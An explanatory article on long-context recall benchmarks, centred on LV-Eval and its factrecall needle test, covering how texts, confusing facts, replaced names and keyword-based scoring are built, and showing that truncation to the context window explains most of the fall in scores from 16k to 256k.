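# Long-context recall benchmarks: LV-Eval, factrecall and the fall in accuracy from 16k to 256k

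## What does a long-context recall test ask of a model?

A long-context recall test measures how well a large language model finds and uses information in a long text. The tester places a fact in the text, or picks one already there, then gives the model the whole text and asks a question that the fact answers. Repeating the question with longer texts shows how accuracy changes with length. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind that uses the same questions at five text lengths, from 16,000 to 256,000 English words or Chinese characters. Factrecall is the part of the benchmark with a single hidden fact.

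### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens. A token can be one character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn").

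A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, usually including its own output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, has a window of one million. *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) counts just over 300,000 tokens in *Moby-Dick*, so either model could take in about three copies of the novel.

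Most long-context tests measure their texts in tokens, but LV-Eval counts English words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a text of 256,000 words is about 341,000 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, which puts the same text between 320,000 and 427,000 tokens.

| LV-Eval length level (English words) | Tokens, at 75 words per 100 | Tokens, at 80 to 60 words per 100 |
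|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 21,000 | 20,000–27,000 |
| 32,000 | 43,000 | 40,000–53,000 |
| 64,000 | 85,000 | 80,000–107,000 |
| 128,000 | 171,000 | 160,000–213,000 |
| 256,000 | 341,000 | 320,000–427,000 |

A model with a 128,000-token window can take in a whole English text at LV-Eval's 64k level but not at its 128k level, because LV-Eval measures the length of English texts in words rather than tokens.

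These estimates are probably a little high, because Yuan and colleagues count punctuation marks as words. If a tenth of the units are punctuation, the top level has 230,400 real words, or about 307,000 tokens at OpenAI's rate. The rules apply only to English, so they can't be used to estimate token counts for LV-Eval's Chinese texts.

Even two counts in tokens may not match, because each family of models splits text differently. Roberts and colleagues found that a pair of long random strings took about 50 tokens in GPT-4o and 75 in Gemini 1.5. For such strings, a window of one million Gemini tokens held only as much text as 700,000 GPT-4o tokens. *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford University leaderboard by Mai and Attia, caps its texts at "128K tokens" but counts by splitting at spaces, so it in effect counts words.

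A context window limits how much text a model can accept, but the model may not use all the text that fits. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks whose difficulty stayed constant. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* suggests two causes. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token can attend to every other, so a text of n tokens contains n² pairs. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models see fewer examples of links between distant parts of a text. Anthropic describes the result as a gradual loss of precision. The article reports no experiment that isolates either cause.

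### The needle in a haystack

Greg Kamradt published the best-known recall test on Twitter in 2023. He took essays by the investor Paul Graham as the "haystack" and inserted one unrelated sentence, the "needle". The needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He gave the model this text and then asked it what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

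Kamradt varied the length of the text and the depth of the needle, where 0 percent is the top of the document and 100 percent the bottom. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show accuracy in a grid of length against depth. For GPT-4 he used 15 lengths between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens and 15 depths, which makes 225 cells. If accuracy drops at every depth once the text passes a certain length, length matters wherever the needle is, but if it drops only in a band of depths, position matters as well.

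In GPT-4's grid, most cells were at 100 percent, but in the longer texts recall began to fail when the needle lay between 10 and 50 percent of the way down. Kamradt tested Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens, on a finer grid of 35 lengths by 35 depths, with more of the depths near the two ends of the document. GPT-4 graded the answers. Claude 2.1's accuracy fell progressively as the text grew longer.

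In the bad cells, the model may often have found the sentence without using it to answer. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic later raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on questions about out-of-place sentences from 27 to 98 percent by adding one sentence to the prompt. Anthropic's explanation was that training had made the model less likely to answer when the document gave too little support for the answer, and a stray remark about sandwiches in a set of essays has no support.

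Within months, the test no longer distinguished the best models from one another. The Decoder wrote that Gemini 1.5 scored up to 100 percent over its entire window and that GPT-4 Turbo was perfect up to 128,000 tokens in Google's benchmarks. More recently, the Google study *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple needle questions with great accuracy at any position, even in a document that nearly fills the window.

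Part of the reason is the wording. Kamradt's question and his needle share eight words in a row, "the best thing to do in San Francisco", and nothing in the essays is a close match, so Hong and colleagues describe the task as direct lexical matching. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) point to the task's locality as another weakness, since a model needs nothing from the rest of the text once it has found the right spot. Summarising a book or counting how often a word occurs requires the whole text. Developers can also train models for the test, and Yuan and colleagues say that most models score highly after such training.

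A full score can also hide differences between models. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Hunyuan-A13B as its developers trained it further on long texts. The ordinary needle score levelled off first, while perplexity, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the words of the correct answer, kept improving until 150 billion tokens. The paper calls this "deceptive saturation".

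However, the needle test is not easy in every form. Roberts and colleagues replaced the essays with a long list of key-value pairs made of random strings, and asked for the value of one key. There was still one needle, and the question still contained an exact match for the key. Most of the 17 models they tested in 2024 were less accurate on longer lists, often especially when the pair was near the middle, though GPT-4o and Jamba-1.5 Large scored perfectly throughout. Models could by then reliably find one conspicuous sentence in ordinary prose, but that did not mean they could find any single item in any long text.

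### Finding a fact, telling it apart, combining it with others

Answering a question about a long text can require several abilities, and many tests combine them in a single score. Suppose the text is forty years of village council minutes, in which one sentence records that Marta Oduya repaired the church clock and no other sentence mentions a clock. Asking who repaired the church clock tests whether the model can locate a fact.

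If two more sentences in the minutes say that Pieter Lind repaired the school clock and Jonas Oduya cleaned the church clock, the question and its answer stay the same. But a model that relies only on "repaired" and "clock" might now answer Pieter Lind, and one that relies only on "church clock" might answer Jonas Oduya. The model now has to distinguish the right fact from similar ones.

Finally, suppose the minutes mention, two hundred pages later, that Marta Oduya was born in Velden. The tester asks in which town the person who repaired the church clock was born. Neither sentence alone contains the answer, so the model has to combine them.

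Papers use different terms for the added text, which can make their results hard to compare. Hong and colleagues use "distractor" for a sentence similar to the needle that does not quite answer the question, such as advice from a college professor when the question is about advice from a college classmate. They call unrelated text "irrelevant content". Yuan and colleagues call unrelated text a "distracting document" and a sentence similar to the needle a "confusing fact". A result that "distractors" lower the score can therefore refer to either kind of text.

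To find out which ability is failing, researchers have to vary one at a time. Roberts and colleagues did so with their random strings. In one task, they gave the model up to 25 keys at once and asked for all the values. In another, each value was the key to another pair elsewhere in the list, forming a chain of up to 25 steps, and the model had to give the final value. Adding more keys made little difference to the stronger models, but chains were much harder, so a model that can retrieve many separate items may still fail to connect them. In the longest lists, many models got almost none of the chains right. Most models also did far better when the chain ran forward through the text than when it ran backward.

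Benchmarks usually mark this difference by labelling questions single-hop or multi-hop. A single-hop question needs one piece of evidence, and a multi-hop question needs several from different places in the text. "Who repaired the church clock?" is single-hop, with or without the confusing sentences. The question about the repairer's birthplace is multi-hop.

Real multi-hop questions tend to need all these abilities together. One in LV-Eval asks when the director of the film *Nallavan Vazhvan* died. The passage about the film names the director, and a biography elsewhere in the text gives the date. Llama 3 took its answer from a passage about a different director. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't match the name exactly because the film passage abbreviates the director's first name. If so, the model failed to tell two people apart on a question that the benchmark counts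 as a test of combining facts.

### Made-up texts and existing documents

Tests also differ in where their material comes from. Kamradt's needle and the random strings are synthetic, meaning the tester writes the fact and decides where it goes. The tester can easily produce thousands of cases, change the length without changing the question, and know that the text contains exactly one right answer. But these tests are less realistic, since hardly anyone needs to look up a random string in a list of thousands. Roberts and colleagues chose such strings because they carry almost no meaning, which leaves length and position as the main things that can affect the score.

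Other tests use existing documents, such as novels or encyclopedia articles. These are closer to what people use long-context models for, but someone has to write and check the questions, and a novel cannot be extended from 16,000 to 256,000 words without becoming a different text. The model may also have learned the plot during training. ∞Bench, from which Mai and Attia took questions about English novels, replaced the names of main characters to reduce that risk.

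Many benchmarks combine the two by taking real questions and the passages that answer them, then adding other passages until the text reaches the desired length. Two of the five tasks on Mai and Attia's leaderboard work this way, as does most of LV-Eval. The individual passages are natural prose, but the combined text is artificial.

### What a score leaves open

If a model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly at 16,000 words and 50 percent at 256,000, the drop has several possible causes. The longer text may not have fitted into the context window, so the model never received the answer. The text may have contained more sentences that resemble the answer. Or the length alone may have made the model do worse, even though it had everything it needed and nothing to confuse it. A user would want to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. A larger window, for example, helps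 only if the text did not fit.

A score of 90 percent is also hard to interpret. A right answer shows that the model retrieved the fact from the text only if it could not have produced the answer another way, such as from memory. Even when the answer did come from the text, the model may have only needed to find a sentence that repeats the words of the question.

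## How are LV-Eval and factrecall built and scored?

Yuan and colleagues published LV-Eval in February 2024 and revised the paper in October 2025. Each question has five texts, which contain the same evidence passages but different amounts of surrounding text.

LV-Eval has eleven datasets, six in English and five in Chinese. The paper counts 1,729 question-answer pairs, which makes 8,645 texts. Each factrecall dataset has only one question, which the paper counts 200 times, once for each position of the needle, so there are 1,331 different questions.

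| Dataset | Language | Questions | Type | Confusing facts | Replacement rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loogle-SD-mixup | English | 160 | Single-hop | No | None |
| multifieldqa-en-mixup | English | 101 | Single-hop | Yes | 476 |
| factrecall-en | English | 1 | Single-hop | Yes | 3 |
| loogle-CR-mixup | English | 99 | Multi-hop | No | None |
| loogle-MR-mixup | English | 139 | Multi-hop | No | None |
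| hotpotwikiqa-mixup | English | 124 | Multi-hop | Yes | 232 |
| lic-mixup | Chinese | 197 | Single-hop | Yes | None |
| cmrc-mixup | Chinese | 200 | Single-hop | No | 786 |
| multifieldqa-zh-mixup | Chinese | 133 | Single-hop | Yes | 424 |
| factrecall-zh | Chinese | 1 | Single-hop | Yes | 3 |
| dureader-mixup | Chinese | 176 | Multi-hop | No | None |

Nine of the datasets take their questions from public collections. Those in hotpotwikiqa-mixup, for example, come from two sets of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, and those in cmrc-mixup come from a Chinese reading-comprehension test that also uses Wikipedia. For the two multifieldqa datasets, the developers removed questions that a model could answer with common sense, and for dureader-mixup they dropped 24 of 200 because the answers were longer than 360 words. They wrote only the two factrecall questions themselves.

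The overall score at each length level is the unweighted average of the scores on the eleven datasets, so the single question in factrecall-en counts as much as all 200 questions in cmrc-mixup. For example, ChatGLM3-6B-32k, an open Chinese model with a 32,000-token context window, averages 30.7 out of 100 at 16k, and 8.3 of those points come from factrecall-en.

### Building the five texts

The question about the director of *Nallavan Vazhvan* has two supporting documents, a passage about the film and a biography of the director. To build a text around such documents, the developers took passages from other questions in the same source that they had not selected. They added these distracting documents one at a time until the word count reached the length level, then shuffled, numbered and joined all the passages. In the 16k text, the biography is passage 15 and the passage about the film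 is passage 30.

The length levels are approximate. This 16k text has 21,447 words, while the 16k texts of factrecall-en have about 14,000. Lengths across the benchmark range from 11,896 to 387,406 words or characters, so the longest text is about 50% longer than the top level of 256k.

Besides length, the five texts for a question differ in the depth of the evidence, because shuffling moves it each time, and they may differ in how similar the added passages are to the evidence. These differences should largely even out over a hundred or more questions, but they make it hard to learn much from a single question.

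In hotpotwikiqa-mixup and dureader-mixup, the pieces of evidence are also farther apart in longer texts, because the developers shuffled the supporting documents separately. Two randomly placed passages are on average a third of the text apart, which is about 5,000 words at 16k and 85,000 at 256k. A model that does worse on these questions at 256k may have found both facts but failed to connect them over the longer distance.

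### Confusing facts

Six of the datasets also contain confusing facts, which GPT-4 drafted and people revised. GPT-4's instructions were to write two per question and to try again if either could answer the question directly. In the prompt's example, the question is how much the bid limits for sections A, B and C of the Wuzhou ring expressway come to. One confusing fact gives a price for sections A, B and C of an expressway in Fuzhou, and the other gives a price for sections D, E and F in Wuzhou.

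Annotators still had to check the drafts. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a passage that describes Albert Einstein as one of the founders of modern physics. GPT-4's first draft called him an Italian astronomer, which contradicts the passage, so an annotator changed the name to Albert Beverley. The second draft was about a mathematician called John Einstein, and the annotator kept that name.

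Two master's students in linguistics reviewed the confusing facts for all 557 questions in three days. They rewrote those that contradicted the original text and those that were too weak to confuse a model. The developers then inserted the confusing facts at random points in the text.

A 256k text gets no more of these sentences than a 16k text, so they are sixteen times as sparse. The longer text may still contain more misleading material, but only if some of the distracting documents happen to resemble the evidence. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. For most of its questions about Wikipedia, it instead fills the text with the passages that a search model ranked as most relevant, leaving out any that contain the answer. Longer texts therefore contain more passages on related subjects. This is closer to what a model receives from a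 real search system, but it makes the effect of length harder to separate from the effect of similar passages.

### Replaced names and phrases

To keep models from answering from memory, annotators replaced selected names and phrases throughout the text, the question and the answer. They then revised the replacements until the text had no contradictions.

Under the guidelines, annotators had to choose words clearly different from the originals and change as much of the sentence as possible. They had to prioritize replacing words without synonyms, since a word with several synonyms is hard to replace everywhere. The new statement could be factually false as long as it was consistent throughout the text.

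One question asks in which "participant" Simon English was elected to the New Zealand Parliament, and the reference answer is "In the McDonald's participant". English, later prime minister, entered Parliament for the Wallace electorate, so the annotators seem to have changed "electorate" to "participant" and "Wallace" to "McDonald's". A model can't answer this question from memory, but it has to work with a sentence that makes little sense.

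Some models identify a statement as false and give the real-world answer instead. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt's instruction is to answer only from the text. That seems fair, but the score doesn't distinguish this failure from not finding the passage.

The annotators made 1,924 replacements in six datasets, which together have 560 different questions. The other 771 questions, more than half of the total, keep their original wording, so a model may still know some of the answers. The test data are public, and Yuan and colleagues warn that developers could train a model on them to get a high score, and that the model might then learn the false facts as true.

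### The factrecall question

Factrecall is LV-Eval's version of Kamradt's needle test. The English haystack comes from PG-19, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg, and the Chinese one from *Journey to the West*, a sixteenth-century novel. The developers inserted the needle at 200 evenly spaced positions at each of the five length levels, which makes 1,000 texts per language. At the nominal lengths, neighbouring positions are 80 words apart at 16k and 1,280 at 256k.

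The English sample in the paper uses *The Ragged-Trousered Philanthropists*, a novel about house painters. A short biography in the middle of the text describes Ludwig Beethoven as a German-American theoretical physicist who came up with E=mc² and won the Nobel Prize in 1921. It ends with the sentence "He is widely regarded as one of the founders of modern physics." The question asks for the name of the scientist "widely acclaimed as the foundational figure of modern physics", and the reference answer is "Ludwig Beethoven".

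The life described is Einstein's, so a model that relies on memory would answer "Einstein" and get no points. The two confusing facts also have new names. The Italian astronomer is now David Beckham, "regarded as one of the pioneers of modern astronomy", and the mathematician is now John Beverley, "often referred to as one of the founders of modern mathematics". These three name changes probably account for the three replacement rules in each factrecall dataset.

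Beethoven is the only right answer based on the text alone. Nobody else in the sample is connected with the founding of modern physics, and the passage about Beckham mentions only "significant contributions" to the field. The wording is a little loose, since the question is about "the foundational figure" and Beethoven is described in the needle as "one of the founders".

Beckham's biography is recognisably Galileo's. In the early seventeenth century he observes the sky with a telescope, discovers Jupiter's four major moons and studies free fall. Many people call Galileo the father of modern physics, so a model that recognised the biography would have some reason from outside knowledge to answer "David Beckham", despite the prompt's instruction to use only the text.

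The Chinese version is probably harder. Its passage about Beckham calls him the founder of modern astronomy, using the same word for "founder" (*dianjizhe*) as the needle, while the English passage calls him only "one of the pioneers". The three names also look more alike in Chinese, where Beethoven (Beiduofen), Beckham (Beikehanmu) and Beverley (Beifuli) all start with the same character. The developers wrote the Chinese needle in an old literary style that suits the novel, while the English one reads like an encyclopedia entry and stands out from the surrounding story.

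Yuan and colleagues report that at 16k, the passage about Beckham misled Llama-3-8B-Instruct in every Chinese answer but in only 32 percent of the English ones. They suggest that the model resists interference less well in some languages than in others. But the closer wording of the Chinese passage could explain at least part of the gap.

The 200 positions in factrecall control where the needle appears much better than shuffling does in the other datasets. But all 200 trials use the same question and needle, so they can't show whether a model would do equally well with a different fact, or with the same fact in a less conspicuous sentence. Yen and colleagues place the answer at only six depths in most of their Wikipedia tasks, but they use many questions.

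### The two-stage score

Many tests that ask for a free-form answer score it with F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 gives every word equal weight, so a wrong answer can score higher than one that gets the key word right. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the reference answer is "Attention is all you need". The wrong answer "CNN is all you need" shares four of its five words with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 4/5 and its F1 is 0.80. "Attention matters" has the key word but shares no others, so its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/5 and its F1 is 0.29.

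LV-Eval scores each answer in two stages. People mark the keywords in each reference answer, and the program first checks what share of them the model's answer contains. If the share does not exceed a threshold (0.4 for English and 0.2 for Chinese), the score is zero. Otherwise, the program removes common words such as "the" and "of" from both answers and calculates F1 on the remaining words.

| Answer | Plain F1 | Keyword recall | Two-stage score |
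|---|---|---|---|
| CNN is all you need | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention matters | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 to 0.67 |

With "attention" as the keyword, the order of the two answers reverses. "CNN is all you need" has a keyword recall of zero, so it scores zero. "Attention matters" passes, and its final score depends on which words the program removes. If the program removes none, the score stays at 0.29. If it removes "is", "all", "you" and "need", the reference contains only "attention", so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

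The McDonald's question illustrates both stages using words on the list. The reference answer is "In the McDonald's participant". The answer "In the KFC's participant" has a plain F1 of 0.67, because the usual calculation ignores "the" and two of the other three words match. Its two-stage score is zero because "McDonald's" is missing. "In the McDonald's outlander" also has a plain F1 of 0.67. It passes the keyword check, but the second stage also ignores "in", so only one of the two remaining words matches and the score drops to 0.50.

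The developers made the list of removed words by counting which words in answers from Llama2-7B-Chat and ChatGLM3-6B-32k most often matched the reference answers. They then picked out the uninformative words from the top 100 by hand. Two people marked the keywords for 955 reference answers within one day, which allows about a minute for each.

The thresholds allow incomplete answers. In English, one keyword out of two is enough, but one out of three is not. In Chinese, one out of four is enough. The paper doesn't explain why the Chinese threshold is lower, and the difference makes close comparisons between English and Chinese scores less reliable.

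LV-Eval scores two of its datasets differently from the rest. For dureader-mixup, which has long reference answers, it removes uninformative words and uses ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference. For cmrc-mixup, according to the paper, it uses F1 without the keyword check. LV-Eval's overall average therefore combines three kinds of score.

### Why a right answer can score low

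Correct answers can still score too low, because the keyword check only deals with wrong answers that score too high. If a model replies to the factrecall question with "The founder of modern physics is Ludwig Beethoven", the program removes "the" and "of", leaving six words, two of which match the reference. Precision is 2/6, recall is 1 and the score is 0.50. A model that replies with just the name gets 1, though both answers are correct.

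For a model that gives short answers, the factrecall score is close to accuracy. ChatGLM3-6B-32k has English scores of 91.5, 89, 46, 24 and 12.5 at the five levels. Each of the 200 trials is worth half a point, so multiples of 0.5 would be expected if every answer were either fully right or fully wrong. A wordier model's score can be much lower than its accuracy.

This may help explain why Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores only 2.72 on factrecall-en at 16k, which allows at most five perfect answers out of 200, even though four of the six answers that Yuan and colleagues print at that level are simply "Ludwig Beethoven." They also say that the confusing facts misled the model only 32 percent of the time. Perhaps most of the other answers were long, or the printed answers come from a different run. The Chinese figures are also inconsistent, because a model that always answered "Beckham" should score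 zero, but the table gives 2.18. Very low factrecall scores in the paper are therefore weak evidence that a model failed to find the needle.

Other people can reproduce LV-Eval's scores. LOOM-Scope's *LVEval*, a documentation page for software that runs long-context benchmarks, reports a rerun of the whole benchmark with Llama2-7B-32k-Instruct. The average was 13.3 at 16k, against 13.7 in the paper, and 2.9 at 256k in both. The largest difference at any length was 0.4 points. One would expect the results to be close because LV-Eval has models choose the most probable token at each step, which removes most of the randomness. A rerun with the same scoring method would also repeat any unfairness to wordy models.

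### How the score changes the fall in accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested their scoring method on ChatGLM3-6B-32k's answers to cmrc-mixup. The model receives only part of any text longer than its window. At 256k it receives 12.5 percent, so a model that relies on the text alone should find the answer about one time in eight at best.

| Score on cmrc-mixup | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
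| Visible share (percent) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Plain F1 | 66.49 | 59.99 | 38.71 | 31.76 | 26.43 |
| With keyword check | 57.67 | 52.18 | 28.92 | 21.07 | 15.45 |
| With keyword check and words removed | 51.21 | 46.34 | 20.71 | 14.16 | 8.38 |

At 256k, the model scores 26.43 on plain F1, more than twice the visible share. Much of that score must come from chance matches or something other than the passage with the answer. The keyword check brings the score down to 15.45, and removing the uninformative words brings it to 8.38, below the visible share.

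Together, the two corrections lower the score by 14 to 18 points at every length level, which is about a quarter of the plain score at 16k but two thirds at 256k. For the same answers, the model's score at 256k is 40 percent of its 16k score by plain F1, but only 16 percent by the revised score.

The revised score is more plausible, but a result below 12.5 doesn't prove that it is accurate. Any strict enough scoring method would give a result that low, including one that marked down right answers for being wordy. The developers also relied partly on ChatGLM3's answers to choose which words to remove, so the correction might work less well for other models.

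This table also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that cmrc-mixup has no annotated keywords because its reference answers are already short. The table includes scores with a keyword check, and its last row is identical to the model's cmrc-mixup scores in the main results. The developers may have treated the whole reference answer as the keyword, or the description of the scoring may be wrong. It is unclear from the paper which rule produced the published cmrc-mixup scores.

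### Scoring with a judge model

A tester can ask another language model whether an answer is right, as Kamradt did with GPT-4, instead of counting words. Yen and colleagues use GPT-4o to grade answers to questions about books and film scripts. GPT-4o is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It gives 0 or 1 for fluency and 0 to 3 for correctness, where 1 means partly correct and 3 means correct and relevant. The final score is the product of the two, scaled to 100.

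A judge can accept a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, and it need not deduct points from a correct answer for being a full sentence. It would presumably give "CNN is all you need" a zero for correctness without anyone marking keywords first.

For summaries, Yen and colleagues apply the idea of F1 to claims instead of words. GPT-4o splits the reference summary into single claims and checks how many of them the model's summary supports, which gives recall. For precision, it checks how many of the sentences in the model's summary the reference supports. The final score is the resulting F1 multiplied by a fluency score of 0 or 1.

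The choice of metric makes a large difference. On summaries of legal documents with 128,000 tokens of input, GPT-4o scores 23.8 on ROUGE-L and the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B scores 22.0, so the two look almost equally good. With GPT-4o as the judge, they score 53.5 and 15.1. GPT-4o gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a higher score than itself, 58.3, although a judge might favour its own summaries. As the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's judged score rises by more than ten points, while its ROUGE-L score rises by less than two.

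A judge model costs money to run and can make mistakes. Scores are also comparable only if everyone uses the same version of the judge, which is why Yen and colleagues name the exact release of GPT-4o. When the answer is a short fact, as in their needle tests, they don't use a judge and instead count the model's output as right if it contains the reference answer word for word.

That simpler rule would give the correct answer "The founder of modern physics is Ludwig Beethoven" full marks instead of half. But it would also give full marks to "Ludwig Beethoven and David Beckham", even though the model has failed to distinguish the needle from the confusing fact. LV-Eval's two-stage score gives that answer 0.67, more than it gives the correct sentence.

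## Why did LV-Eval scores fall between 16k and 256k?

Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024, with context windows between 4,000 and about a million tokens. Newer models have since replaced them, but the scores are detailed enough to show where a fall in accuracy comes from. The table gives four models' scores on factrecall-en and on the whole benchmark. The overall averages are calculated from the paper's scores for the eleven datasets.

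| Model (window in tokens) | Test | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B (32k) | factrecall-en | 91.5 | 89.0 | 46.0 | 24.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (128k) | factrecall-en | 98.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (128k) | factrecall-en | 85.2 | 88.4 | 93.3 | 81.9 | 48.0 |
| Llama3-8B-1M (1,048k) | factrecall-en | 68.0 | 67.2 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 58.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (32k) | All eleven | 30.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
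| Qwen2.5-72B (128k) | All eleven | 42.4 | 40.3 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (128k) | All eleven | 37.7 | 37.1 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama3-8B-1M (1,048k) | All eleven | 22.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 12.1 |

On factrecall-en, ChatGLM3-6B's score roughly halves each time the text doubles beyond 32k. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B have windows four times as large, and their scores hold up until 128k, then fall by about 40 percent. Llama3-8B-1M, a version of Llama 3 with an extended window, has the lowest score of the four at 16k and the highest at 256k.

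GPT-4 did far worse than any of them. Yuan and colleagues tested a version with an 8,000-token window, too small to hold a whole text even at 16k. It scored 23.4 at 16k and 1.8 at 256k. They left out the version with a 128,000-token window because of the cost.

### How much of the text the model receives

When a text is too long for a model, Yuan and colleagues cut out the middle and join the beginning to the end. If the needle was in the part they cut, the model never receives it.

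Suppose the text has length L and the window has length W. The model receives the first W/2 and the last W/2 of the text. If the needles are evenly spread, the share of them that it receives is

(W/2 + W/2) / L = W / L.

A model that finds every needle it receives, and never guesses the answer when the needle is missing, scores exactly W/L, the visible share. Yuan and colleagues derive the same ratio and call it the ideal score. In practice it is slightly lower, because the question and instructions also take up part of the window.

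ChatGLM3-6B is a good test case because Yuan and colleagues also ran it on easier versions of factrecall-en. The last row of the table is calculated by dividing the score on the full test by the visible share.

| ChatGLM3-6B on factrecall-en | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible share (percent) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| No confusing facts, original names | 100 | 98.5 | 49.5 | 25 | 13 |
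| No confusing facts, replaced names | 100 | 98.5 | 49.5 | 25 | 13 |
| Full test | 91.5 | 89 | 46 | 24 | 12.5 |
| Full test, percent of visible share | 91.5 | 89 | 92 | 96 | 100 |

Without confusing facts, the scores are all within 1.5 points of the visible share, or three needles out of 200. They are also the same whether the scientist is called Einstein or Beethoven. If the model had been answering from memory when the needle was missing, changing the name would have lowered its score.

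On the full test, the score falls 79 points, from 91.5 at 16k to 12.5 at 256k. If the model had still answered correctly for 91.5 percent of the needles it received, truncation alone would have lowered its score to 11.4. Truncation therefore accounts for the whole fall, without any forgetting.

The model does slightly better on the needles it receives as the texts get longer, probably because truncation often removes the confusing facts too. Yuan and colleagues give this as one reason confusing facts lower scores less in longer texts.

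At every level from 64k up, ChatGLM3-6B processed only about 32,000 tokens. Its 256k score therefore comes from a 32k test in which the answers to seven out of eight questions were missing from the text it processed. The score does not show that the model can recall everything in a 256,000-word text.

The close match is surprising because the window is measured in tokens and the texts in words. At OpenAI's rate, a 32k text would have about 43,000 tokens, and the model would receive only three quarters of it. But the factrecall-en texts are shorter than their labels, with only about 14,000 units at 16k. If the other levels fall short by the same proportion and a tenth of the units are punctuation, a 32k text has about 33,600 tokens. The model would then receive about 95, 48, 24 and 12 percent of the texts at 32k, 64k, 128k and 256k, which is again close to the scores. In this dataset, the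 shorter texts roughly offset the difference between words and tokens, but this may not hold in others.

The Chinese version shows a further loss. With replaced names and no confusing facts, ChatGLM3-6B scores 91.8, 78, 41, 17.2 and 8.5. Divided by the same visible shares, this is 92 percent at 16k but only 68 percent at 256k, so truncation explains most of the fall but not all of it. (With the original names the model still scores 58.2 at 256k, presumably because it knows about Einstein.)

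### Newer tests of the same rule

The visible share doesn't depend on which part of the text is missing, provided the needles are evenly spread. In *Artificial Hippocampus Networks for Efficient Long-Context Modeling*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) restricted Qwen2.5-7B to the first 128 tokens of a text and a sliding window of the most recent 32,640. The test texts were 128,000 tokens long, so about 25 percent of each was visible. On the simplest needle test in the RULER benchmark, the model found 98.6 percent of the needles when it could attend to the whole text and 26.8 percent with the restriction.

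Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, directly measured how often an answer survives when text is cut. One test was MRCR, in which the model reads a long conversation containing several identical requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The request and its reply are next to each other, so they work like a single needle. When Arjmandi cut out the middle of the conversation, keeping 75, 50 or 25 percent of the text, the pair survived in 74, 52 and 26 percent of cases respectively.

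The scores of recent models fall in the same way. Another of Arjmandi's tests, BABILong, hides simple statements about people and objects in old books. On its easiest task, with texts of 32,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 95 percent of the questions correctly when it was given the whole text, and 70, 55 and 30 percent when it was given 75, 50 and 25 percent of the text. Each score comes from only 20 questions, and the model could sometimes guess the answer (a room), but the scores are close to the share of the text it was given.

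Arjmandi then removed just as much text but kept all the hidden statements. Opus 4.7 answered 95 percent of the same questions correctly with a quarter of the text. Over three BABILong tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31 when the middle was missing, but rose from 0.93 to 0.95 when the statements stayed in. The loss of evidence therefore caused the fall. The median text was only about 7,000 tokens long, so the experiment gives little evidence of how either model would read 256,000 words.

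### A false weakness in the middle

Cutting out the middle of a text also distorts the length-by-depth grid that testers use to display needle results. With a 32k window, ChatGLM3-6B receives the following parts of the text.

| Length level | Depths it receives (percent) | Depths it never receives (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 64k | 0–25 and 75–100 | 25–75 |
| 128k | 0–12.5 and 87.5–100 | 12.5–87.5 |
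| 256k | 0–6.25 and 93.75–100 | 6.25–93.75 |

With truncation, even a model with perfect recall would seem on the grid to have a blind spot in the middle that widens as the text grows. Someone who didn't know about the cut could easily conclude that the model uses only the beginning and end of a document. Models can have a real weakness in the middle, but it would also appear in texts that fit the window. A weakness caused by truncation appears only when the text outgrows the window, and it has sharp edges at the depths in the table.

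If the tester keeps only the end of the text, as a sliding window does, the model falsely appears weak at the beginning instead. The average score is the same.

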